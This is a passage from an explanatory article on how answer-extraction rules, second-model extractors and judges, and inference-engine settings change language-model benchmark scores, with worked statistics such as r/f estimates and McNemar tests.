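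The choice of policy can also change which model ranks first. The next table applies three policies to results from a sample of 22,021 OpenTWBench questions and also shows the upper bound. Only boxed answers count as readable, and the last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Boxed | Marked wrong | Random guess | Dropped | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 99.9% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
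| gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.9% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 89.2% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.0% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Nemotron ranks fourth of these six models when missing answers count as wrong, third when they are replaced with random guesses, and first when the evaluator drops them. We can't tell which rank is correct, because its possible scores range from 76.0% to 86.8%, and the three models above it in the first ranking all score within that range. Other comparisons are clear. For example, Mistral-Large beats gpt-oss whatever the few missing answers were, because its lowest possible score is above gpt-oss's highest.

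Parse rates are useful even when nobody can recover the missing answers. Since finding that a model had copied 甲 from the prompt, Huang and colleagues have treated an unusual parse rate for one model on one subject as a sign of a fault in the evaluation.

### A fallback that favoured some models

OpenTWBench's stated rule counted a response without a readable box as wrong. But until 14 October 2026, when a response had no box, the software behind its public leaderboard took a letter from the start of the response or, failing that, any option letter in the text. Huang and colleagues found the mismatch after about six weeks and rescored everything. The correction changed 185 of the 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points and 73 by between one and ten. The median change was −2.4 points.

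They object to the fallback because it rewarded models for ignoring the format. Boxed answers had to meet the strict rule, but a model that never used a box was scored entirely by the lenient rule. Under the old scoring, a model that boxed 6% of its exam answers ranked two places above one that boxed 95%.

The model with few boxes may simply have known more, so that example doesn't prove unfairness. The stronger objection is that accepting any letter can give credit by accident. A response that discusses all four options without choosing one contains every letter, so it will sometimes match the answer key. Because this rule applied only to responses without a box, it raises f, the chance of crediting a wrong or absent answer, most for the models that use boxes least.

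Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, the model adapted for Taiwan, shows why it helps that the leaderboard now prints both a strict and a lenient score. OpenTWBench also has a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan, on which this model used boxes much more often:

| | Examinations | Everyday Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a box | 32.2% | 67.0% |
| Strict score | 16.5% | 38.8% |
| Accuracy on boxed answers | 51% | 58% |
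| Lenient score | 47.9% | 55.4% |

The model is 22 points better on everyday knowledge under the strict score and 7.5 points better under the lenient score, so about two thirds of the apparent difference comes from how often it put its answer in a box.

If the lenient rule also extracts the boxed answers correctly, the model was right on about 46% of the examination responses without a box (31.4 / 67.8) and 51% of those with one. The model may have used boxes slightly more often on questions it was more likely to get right, or the lenient rule may have extracted some answers incorrectly. But 46% is far above the 25% expected if the rule were only picking up stray letters, so most of the unboxed responses must have contained a real answer.

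The table caption in the OpenTWBench paper describes the strict figures as accuracy on boxed responses alone, but this contradicts the paper's text. The text is right, because a model that gets 47.9% under the lenient rule would hardly score 16.5%, well below guessing, on the answers it boxed. Readers can often use the parse rate in this way to work out which denominator a paper used.

The policy also affects what researchers conclude about training. Huang and colleagues asked whether models tuned for Taiwan do relatively better on everyday knowledge than on examinations. The seven models tuned this way ranked an average of 6.9 places higher on the everyday test with strict scores, and 15.6 places higher with lenient scores. Three of the seven put their answers in a box on fewer than 7% of questions, so their strict scores were near zero on both tests and couldn't show any difference.

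### When long responses are the subject of the study

Marking missing answers wrong is the simplest policy, but it is risky in a study of response length, because length affects how easily an extraction rule can find the answer. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 questions with a 512-token cap and counted unreadable responses as wrong. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the questions. When Hakim asked for brief answers to these questions, the accuracy of four large models rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the accuracy of three small models fell by about 3 points. Hakim concludes that large models make errors because they write too much.

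Easier extraction could explain part of the gain. The brief prompt for multiple-choice questions asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation, so it changed the format as well as the length. For GSM8K, the main pattern accepts a number after an equals sign, so longer working gives it more chances to pick the wrong number. The loose rule that did badly on Verma's saved responses also accepted numbers after an equals sign. On the selected ARC-Easy questions, the small models led by 71.4 points before the change. That lead is surprising on school science questions, and failed extraction would be a less surprising cause than a lack of knowledge.

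The cap is probably not the main cause, since the large models' responses to these questions had a median length of 197 tokens. Hakim also checked 200 random responses by hand and found that extraction was correct in 98.5%. But Hakim selected the 115 questions because large models scored badly on them, so they would also include the questions on which the extraction rule failed for large models. The parse rate for each group of models under each prompt, together with a hand check of responses to those 115 questions, would show how much of the 26-point gain came from better answers.

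## Can a second model read answers more reliably than a pattern?

People can usually tell what answer a response gives even when no pattern matches it. A second language model can do the same job much faster, and evaluators use these models in two ways.

An extractor receives the response, usually with the question and its options, and copies out the final answer as a letter or number, or reports that there is none. A program then compares the result with the reference answer, which the extractor never receives. A judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and returns a verdict. For the question about Janet's ducks, an extractor would return "18" and a judge would return "correct". Some systems do both jobs, such as the judge described in *xVerify* (2025), which finds the final answer and compares it with the reference answer.

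A judge is more useful when a right answer can take many forms. For the question about peeling potatoes, it could accept both 95 minutes and 5,700 seconds. But a verdict of right or wrong doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones, so the evaluator can't calculate the parse rate. *CompassVerifier* (2025) avoids this with a third category for invalid responses. An extractor's output is also easier to check than a judge's verdict, because anyone can look for the extracted answer in the response.

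### A model trained to find answers

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models solely to extract answers. GPT-4 labelled 26,900 training responses twice, using different prompts, and people relabelled all the mathematics responses and any others whose two labels differed. The researchers then tested the extractors on 4,482 hand-labelled responses to tasks outside the training data. The table shows how often each method extracted the answer correctly.

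| Method | Option letters | Mathematics | All types it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass patterns | 77.5% | 68.1% | 74.38% |
| lm-evaluation-harness patterns | 65.9% | 20.9% | 67.80% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 67.0% | 69.57% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8% | 92.3% | 93.42% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.18% |

The paper mainly compares the smallest xFinder, which scored 93.42%, with OpenCompass, the best of three evaluation frameworks, which scored 74.38%. These scores cover different responses, because the OpenCompass patterns handled only letters and mathematics. But xFinder also led by 17 points on letters and 24 on mathematics, so its advantage was real. GPT-4's low score suggests that a general model isn't automatically a good extractor, at least with the prompt it received.

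Better extraction doesn't always change a benchmark score. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the patterns from three frameworks gave scores of 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%, and xFinder gave 80.2%, about the same as the best pattern.

### A thousand hand-labelled responses

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested xFinder independently. Eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,700 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, under four prompts. Four people without access to the answer key then labelled 1,000 of the responses, 250 for each prompt, with either a letter or "no valid answer".

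The next table compares each method with these labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The figures are multiplied by 100. If the four letters are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 84.3 means the method matched the human label on about 88% of responses.

| Prompt | Patterns | Option probabilities | xFinder 0.5B | xFinder 8B | Between people |
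|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.7 | 74.7 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, then "Answer:" and a letter | 84.3 | – | 90.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| "Answer:" and a letter | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five solved examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

When the prompts included solved examples, xFinder did no better than the 18 patterns. It helped more when the models reasoned before answering, but even then the larger xFinder closed less than half of the gap between the patterns and people. Its 5.4-point lead over the patterns in that setting amounts to only about ten of the 250 responses.

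A difference of this size can still change a conclusion. These are MMLU scores for four of the models, with the same request for "Answer:" and a letter in both conditions:

| Model | Patterns: no reasoning | Patterns: reasoning | xFinder: no reasoning | xFinder: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 37.7% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.4% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
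| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning lowered the first three models' measured accuracy by 4 to 5 points when patterns extracted the answers, but barely changed it when xFinder did. The patterns had missed more answers in the longer responses.

### What should an extractor do with a contradiction?

The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses. Of these, 23 contradicted themselves, 15 ran out of tokens, 12 didn't choose any of the options offered, six were refusals and two gave a letter with another option's text. Half of the 58 came from the prompt that asked for reasoning. xFinder returned a letter for responses like these, which caused most of its disagreements with the annotators.

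In one example, a model explains that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which is option A, and then writes "Answer: B. Africa". To test more such cases, Molfese and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash change the final answer in 1,000 responses to contradict the reasoning, and write another 1,000 responses that argued for more than one option. The larger xFinder returned "no valid answer" for only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second. The smaller one did so for less than 1% of each.

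Whether the 1.9% is a failure depends on how the model's answer is defined. Yu and colleagues define it as the one given after the reasoning, so by their definition xFinder should return B in the Venus example. Molfese and colleagues count the same response as having no answer. The choice of definition affects the score only when the final letter matches the key, and just 2.3% of responses in the natural sample were contradictory.

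Extracting a single answer is harder to defend when a response supports several options. In one such response, a model judges all four statements about a cubic function correct. xFinder returned A, the right option, so the response would have been marked correct even though it endorsed every statement.

### When the extractor answers the question itself

An extractor that receives the question may answer it instead of reading the response. Molfese and colleagues tested this with made-up responses that never chose an option, so the only correct output was "no valid answer". One version listed the options, said that the right one was easy to identify, and then broke off.

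On the MMLU questions, the larger xFinder returned a letter for 58.9% of the responses that contained no answer, and 68.2% of those letters were right. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, so the larger model was evidently using its own knowledge. It would have marked about 40% of these responses correct. The smaller xFinder returned a letter for 45.7%, but only 29.3% of its letters were right, so it would have marked about 13% correct.

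A larger extractor isn't always worse in this respect. When the made-up response listed all the options after "The correct option is:", the larger xFinder would have credited it about 11% of the time and the smaller one about 22%. These responses are artificial, so the figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary evaluations. The problem is most likely to occur when a response is unfinished.

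An evaluator can make this harder by giving the extractor the list of options but not the question.

### An audit of a current extractor

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026) used GPT-4o mini to extract answers on most tests. For multiple-choice questions, the model was instructed to return a single letter, or "NONE" if the response asked for clarification, refused or ranked several options.

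One of the researchers then checked 1,280 responses by hand and disagreed with the extraction pipeline on 17, an agreement rate of 98.7%. Ten of the 17 disagreements were on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where agreement was 96.0%. The runs containing those ten had roughly 2,150 TruthfulQA responses in total, so correcting the ten would have raised the average score by at most half a point.

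The audit covered mainly responses that the pipeline had scored as wrong or unreadable, so it could find right answers the extractor had missed but not wrong or absent answers it had credited by accident. The 98.7% is good evidence that r, the chance of crediting a right answer, was high. It provides almost no evidence about f, the chance of crediting a wrong or absent one, on which xFinder did badly. Checking a random sample of the responses scored as correct would have provided that evidence.

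### Making the extractor quote its source

MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a safeguard against invented answers. MedVision tests models on measurements in medical images, such as the size of a tumour, and its published scores count only answers inside set tags. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, rereads every response without the image or the answer key. MedVision calls it a judge, but it works as an extractor:

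1. The extractor finds the answer and quotes the sentence that contains it.
2. A program looks for that quotation in the original response.
3. If the quotation is there, the program reads the numbers from it and ignores the extractor's own copy.
4. The program uses the result only if the original rule found no answer.

This raised the parse rate from 77.0% to 89.7% on tumour sizes and from 73.8% to 90.1% on angles and distances. For Llama 3.2 11B on tumour sizes, the rate rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. The parse rate measures how many answers could be read, whether or not they were right.

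A quotation proves that a number appears in the response, but not that it is the answer. For Janet's eggs, an extractor could quote the intermediate step "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" and pass the check. The check is also weaker for lettered options, because a response may mention an option without choosing it.

MedVision also warns that a second run can give different results, even on identical hardware and with the most probable token chosen every time. Evaluators therefore need to save the extractor's output along with the responses.

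### A judge that doesn't write

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues wanted a judge that used little enough compute to run on every response. Their BERT-as-a-Judge is an encoder, a model that processes a whole text at once and returns a number instead of writing a reply. It takes the question, the response and the reference answer, and returns the probability that the response is correct. A response is scored as correct if that probability is above 0.5.

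They started with an encoder of 210 million parameters and trained it on about a million responses, using verdicts from a large judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, as labels. Training took about 20 GPU-hours. They then measured how often each method agreed with Nemotron on test questions:

| Test | Pattern | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1% | 50.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
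| GPQA | 68.0% | 65.9% | 95.3% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 71.2% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 58.7% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| SQuAD-v2 | 72.3% | 62.7% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| DROP | 77.0% | 69.3% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

On multiple-choice and mathematics tests, the encoder was about as accurate as judges with roughly 60 times as many parameters. On the two tests that ask questions about a passage, it clearly led on SQuAD-v2, which was part of its training data, but trailed both large judges on DROP, which was not. Training mattered more than size. Qwen3 0.6B was no better than a coin toss on MMLU, but reached 94.3% after training on the same data as the encoder.

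Agreement with Nemotron isn't quite the same as agreement with people. If A is a method's agreement with Nemotron, ρ is Nemotron's agreement with people, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

agreement with people = A·ρ + (1 − A)(1 − ρ)

On MMLU, ρ was 96.4%, which gives an estimated agreement with people of about 95% for the encoder and 85% for the pattern. The encoder learned from Nemotron's verdicts, so it probably shares some of Nemotron's errors, but even if it copied all of them, its agreement with people would still be about 95%.

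The encoder takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor, so it could mark all of MMLU in about 47 minutes. MedVision's extractor processed nearly 500,000 responses in about 13 hours, or a tenth of a second each, but it needed two H100 data-centre GPUs. Using a larger judge may not help. Among the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 judges, accuracy levelled off at around 10 billion parameters, and having them reason before the verdict didn't improve it.

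Some of the encoder's lead over the pattern probably exists because the pattern was weak. On multiple-choice tests, the pattern scored Qwen3-32B 23.8 points too low, which dropped the model about 18 places in a ranking of 36. Nearly all of that loss came from extracted text that didn't match the answer key. The pattern takes everything after "Final answer:", so it could return "A) GLUT4" where the key is "A". If that was the usual problem, a line of code to normalise the extracted text would have fixed it without a second model.

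### Which responses should the second model read?

An obvious way to save money is to use the second model only when the pattern finds nothing. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with their encoder, and it recovered little of the lost accuracy:

| Type of test | Pattern | Pattern, then encoder if unreadable | Encoder on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
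| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The encoder never received the responses where the pattern had extracted the wrong text, or the right text in the wrong form.

Another approach is to have the second model check every answer that the rule marks wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) uses this approach for mathematics because rules seldom accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does the same for search questions, calling a judge only if an answer was extracted from the response and doesn't exactly match the reference.

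This approach can only add marks. Let r₁ and f₁ be the rule's chances of crediting right and wrong answers, and r₂ and f₂ the judge's chances on the answers that the rule rejected. Together they give

r = r₁ + (1 − r₁)·r₂

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)·f₂

Suppose the rule has r₁ = 0.85 and f₁ = 0.01, and the judge has r₂ = 0.95 and f₂ = 0.05. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 76.6% with the rule alone and 89.9% with both, so adding the judge removes almost all of the error. If the true accuracy is 20%, the score is 17.8% with the rule alone and 24.6% with both, so the judge makes it less accurate, because most of the answers the judge checks are wrong.

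### Errors that a judge adds

Real judges can be much less accurate than the one in this example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such systems, reports a language-model judge that wrongly accepted 33.6% of answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% on MATH-500. If these are shares of the wrong and right answers respectively, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 79% and one with a true accuracy of 20% would score about 44%, which would cut the gap between them from 70 percentage points to about 35.

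Other judges make the opposite error and reject too many right answers. In another test from the same review, AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. The review cites a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

A judge may also ignore the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to mark responses against the new reference. Half of the responses matched the new reference and half matched the original. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. A judge that rejected every response would score 50%, and the judges'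 most common error was to reject responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

This is a harsh test because random references are often absurd. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 98.1%. The problem matters in practice because benchmarks contain wrong answer keys. A judge that overrides a wrong key may give the fairer mark, but its scores are no longer comparable with those from evaluators that followed the key. An extractor can't override the key because it never receives it.

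Many judge prompts try to stop the model from verifying the answer itself. The one in *VerifyBench* (2025) tells the model not to do this and to rely only on the reference. But Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

### When is a second model worth its cost?

A pattern is usually enough when answers are letters or plain numbers and every model follows the requested format. On the saved last-letter responses that Kurt rescored, an extended set of patterns even did better than the second model, crediting more answers.

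The case for a second model is stronger when answers are phrases, lists or quantities with units. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct and rechecked them with a rule based on Math-Verify, which accepted 22.2%, and a model trained for the task, which accepted 78.7%. The model helped most in subjects such as physics and engineering, where answers take many forms. This comparison can't show which method is more accurate overall, because a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

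A second model is also useful when an evaluator doesn't want to tell models how to format their answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version of their encoder on free-form responses, and it agreed with Nemotron on 97.6% of multiple-choice responses written without format instructions.

Using a second model to judge answers takes labour, because people need to check its verdicts. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes how that language model's developers did this before relying on a judge. An annotator marked three models' answers to 100 questions from each of four tests, and the developers compared these 1,200 marks with the verdicts of both a pattern and a judge. Because the questions were a random sample, this check could also catch wrong answers that the judge had marked correct.

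## How can an evaluator measure the effect of the extraction rule?

An evaluator who has saved a model's responses can apply a new extraction rule to them in seconds, without running the model again. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run each model once and save every response in full, with the ID of its question, before applying any rule.
2. Score these frozen outputs under at least two rules. For each question, record the extracted answer and the mark.
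3. Have people read a random sample and write down the answer each response gives, or "none". They shouldn't know the answer key, the model or what the rules extracted.
4. Use these labels to estimate, for each model and rule, the chance r of crediting a right answer and the chance f of crediting a wrong or absent one.
5. Run the model again only to test changes that can alter what it writes, such as a new prompt.

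### Estimating r and f

The sample should include responses that the rule credited as well as those it didn't. Suppose a rule credits 800 of a model's 1,000 responses, and the evaluator labels 100 from each group:

| | Responses | Right answers in the sample | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited | 800 | 98 of 100 | 784 |
| Not credited | 200 | 30 of 100 | 60 |

The model gave about 844 right answers, and the rule credited 784 of them, so r is about 93%. The rule also credited 16 of the 156 wrong or absent answers, so f is about 10%. The model's estimated accuracy is 84.4%, compared with 80% under the rule.

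With 200 labels, the 95% interval for that estimate is about 2.4 points either way. That is enough to detect a rule that is ten points off, but not to distinguish two models that are one point apart. Each model also needs its own labelled sample.

### How many marks changed in each direction?

On Verma's saved responses, last-number parsing gave 1,192 correct answers out of 1,319 and the marker rule gave 1,159. The totals differ by 33, but the two rules could have disagreed on anywhere from 33 to 287 responses. Only the marks for each question can show how many. Here is one invented possibility:

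| | Marker rule: right | Marker rule: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Last number: right | 1,152 | 40 |
| Last number: wrong | 7 | 120 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the two cells where the marks differ. If b and c are the counts in those cells, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 33² / 47 ≈ 23.2

If neither rule tended to give higher scores, each of the 47 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either rule, and χ² would exceed the usual threshold of 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A split as uneven as 40 to 7 would occur about once in a million times. But if the split were 160 to 127, with the same total number of correct answers under each rule, χ² would be only 3.8, just below the threshold.

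The test has several versions. Babarytskyi and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 21.8 here. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) calculates the coin-toss probability exactly, which is safer when there are few disagreements.

This version of the method was developed to check whether compressing a model makes it less accurate. The two scores are not independent, because both come from the same questions. In a typical case, where each rule gives a score of about 50% and the two rules mark 10% of questions differently, treating the scores as independent makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With the split of 40 to 7, the paired 95% interval for the difference between the rules is about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 to 4.9 if the scores are treated as independent.

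When Huang and colleagues doubled the generation cap, 130 responses became readable and 103 became unreadable. That split gives a χ² of 3.1, so the small improvement in the parse rate could be due to chance.

### Why doesn't a significant difference show which rule is right?

One rule scored exactly 33 more of the frozen outputs as correct than the other did, so the difference on those outputs is certain. A significant result means that a difference in the same direction is likely on other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't mean that the higher-scoring rule is more accurate.

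A rule that credits any response containing the correct number would credit everything that last-number parsing credits, plus many responses that mention the number in their working but conclude something else. Whenever the two rules disagreed, this rule would be the one giving credit, so the test could give an extremely significant result in favour of the worse rule.

To find out which rule is more accurate on these questions, the evaluator has to read the 47 responses where the marks differ. The other 1,272 can't affect the comparison because both rules gave them the same mark. But both rules may have marked some of those responses incorrectly, so the evaluator also needs a labelled sample of them to estimate the model's true accuracy.

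### Does the rule change the gap between two models?

A rule that lowers every score equally does little harm to a comparison. To measure its effect on the gap between models A and B, the evaluator scores both under two rules and calculates

(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

where the numbers refer to the rules. Lyu used this calculation for models before and after reinforcement learning. Across 46 comparisons on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, rules from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points. Lyu's own rule, which reads an answer in a box or in the text, showed 4.0 on the same responses. The choice among the public rules also mattered a great deal. For the same models, test and prompt, the largest and smallest gains they showed differed by a median of 15 points.

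Resampling can give an interval for a difference between two gaps, which McNemar's test doesn't cover. The evaluator randomly draws as many questions as the test has, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to use the same questions for both models and both rules, to keep the results paired. Lyu estimated that 82% of the gain came from format, with an interval of 77% to 87%. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models.

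Lyu's rule could have affected the two kinds of model differently. It found an answer in 87% of the base models' responses and 88% of the trained models', which is reassuring but doesn't show that it extracted the answers correctly. Lyu therefore used two language models to extract answers from 2,720 of the responses, without access to the answer key or any rule's results, and used a third where the two differed. With the answers these models extracted, the share was 77%, so the main finding didn't depend on Lyu's rule.

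### Which changes need a new run?

An evaluator can't measure the effect of a new prompt, generation cap or sampling setting from saved outputs. Option-probability scoring also requires another pass through the model, and forced continuation requires the model to generate new text, although it can start from saved reasoning.

When the prompt and the extraction rule have both changed, two runs are enough to study them separately, because the evaluator can apply both rules to both sets of responses. Suppose the two changes together raised a score from 60% to 76%:

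| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the old prompt | 60% | 72% |
| Responses to the new prompt | 74% | 76% |

The new rule adds 12 points with the old prompt but only 2 with the new prompt. The total gain of 16 points can't be divided cleanly between the rule and the prompt, because a better prompt and a better rule fix many of the same failures. The evaluator should report all four scores, one for each combination of prompt and rule.

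It also helps to run the old setup twice to see how much the score moves when nobody has changed anything on purpose. A small difference in software can alter the responses. When Verma changed only the attention backend, the code that runs one of the model's main calculations, the response text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts.

### The disputed baselines of 2025

In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning made Qwen models much better at mathematics even with poor or meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

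Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven such papers with Qwen's official figures and other standardised evaluations. They found that most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, and that some trained models scored below the corrected score of their starting model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Graphcore Research gives a reported starting score of 49.4% and a corrected score of 64.3% in *Spurious Rewards*, its summary of the paper by Shao and colleagues.

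That is a difference of 14.9 points. If we measure the gains from 64.3% instead, random rewards improved the model by 6.5 points and correct rewards by 14.2. Another reward in the study was for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong. Its gain shrinks from the reported 16.4 points to 1.5.

This subtraction is only a rough guide, because the scores before and after training come from different evaluations. The trained models might also have scored higher under the evaluation where the untrained model scored 64.3%, and the gains would then be larger than those calculated here. A fair comparison requires testing both models with the same procedure.

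The 64.3% comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who did re-evaluate many models under one procedure. They used the same software and type of hardware throughout, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and compared answers mathematically instead of as strings. They averaged three runs on MATH-500 and ten on AIME. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models trained from it:

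| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

The three models trained with reinforcement learning still gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 over a proper baseline. But they gained almost nothing on AIME 2025, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher on MATH-500 than any of them.

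The re-evaluation gave less support to other claims. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over a small DeepSeek model on several mathematics tests. In the re-evaluation, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model.

Using the same procedure for every model can still be unfair to a particular one. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% on MATH-500 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. In Lyu's tests, nearly all of the base model's outputs ran to the token limit, so the 3.3% may partly reflect a failure to stop writing. Hochlehnert and colleagues released their models' outputs, so an evaluator could hand-label a sample to see how many contain a right answer.

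### How much of the baseline gap came from extraction?

Nobody has published how much of the 14.9-point gap came from extraction. Chandak and colleagues list better parsing as one possible correction, along with the right prompt format, recommended sampling temperatures, equal token limits and solved examples. They describe their explanations for individual papers as guesses.

The prompt alone could account for a gap of this size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised it by 15.0 points. A new prompt can also change where a model puts its answer, so part of these gains could come from easier extraction.

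Lyu's results suggest that extraction accounted for little of the gain from training, at least when the prompt asks for a boxed answer. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable responses contained a boxed answer, both before and after training. Rules that accept only boxed answers therefore showed almost the same gain as Lyu's broader rule. But the default system message for Qwen2.5-Math-7B asks for a boxed answer, and an evaluation that omitted this message could have had many more extraction failures.

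Hochlehnert and colleagues measured other sources of variation. On AIME 2024, changing either the random seed or the sampling temperature could move a score by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved it by up to 8. The test has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points.

The same paper also compares two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, using three seeds. One model scored 26.6% under both, and the other scored 22.2% under lighteval and 17.7% under evalchemy, a difference of about four answers out of 90. The frameworks can differ in their prompt templates, the software that runs the model, and extraction, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the extraction rule.

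Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and the output for every question. Anyone could then apply a second extraction rule to those outputs and find out within minutes how much of a baseline's low score was due to extraction.

### Can software change the score of an identical model?

An inference engine is the program that runs a trained model and generates its text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same weights, prompts, numerical precision and graphics card, and always took the most probable token. These are their GSM8K scores for three of the models:

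| Engine | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 90.8% | 84.2% | 78.5% |
| llama.cpp | 90.5% | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 90.5% | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 90.5% | 84.5% | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 90.8% | 74.3% | 61.9% |

The DeepSeek model's scores differ by 16.6 points across engines, while Qwen3 4B's differ by less than half a point. Most of the large differences came from default settings that the researchers could correct. Ollama added an extra token to mark the beginning of the text, and removing it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. This is a bad setting for arithmetic because solutions have to repeat numbers, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points. LMDeploy added the extra token too, and removing it raised the score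 to about 78.2%, in line with most of the other engines.

Smaller differences remained after these corrections. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the response may then differ. These effects did not consistently raise or lower scores. Prefix caching, for example, reuses stored results for text the engine has already processed. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA by 3.5 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. GPQA had 198 questions, so these are net changes of seven correct answers and one correct answer.

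The difference between two scores can be smaller than the number of answers that changed. With Ollama, the DeepSeek model's final answer differed from the reference on 27.4% of GSM8K questions, or about 361, but the scores differed by only 219 correct answers.

The models ranked in the same order as in the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, mostly because their scores were far apart. The exception was on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by five answers under transformers but trailed it by one under LMDeploy.

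Extraction failures could cause some of these differences, since an engine that changes the text can also change where the answer appears. An evaluator could test this by scoring each engine's saved responses under two extraction rules.

### What does another team need?

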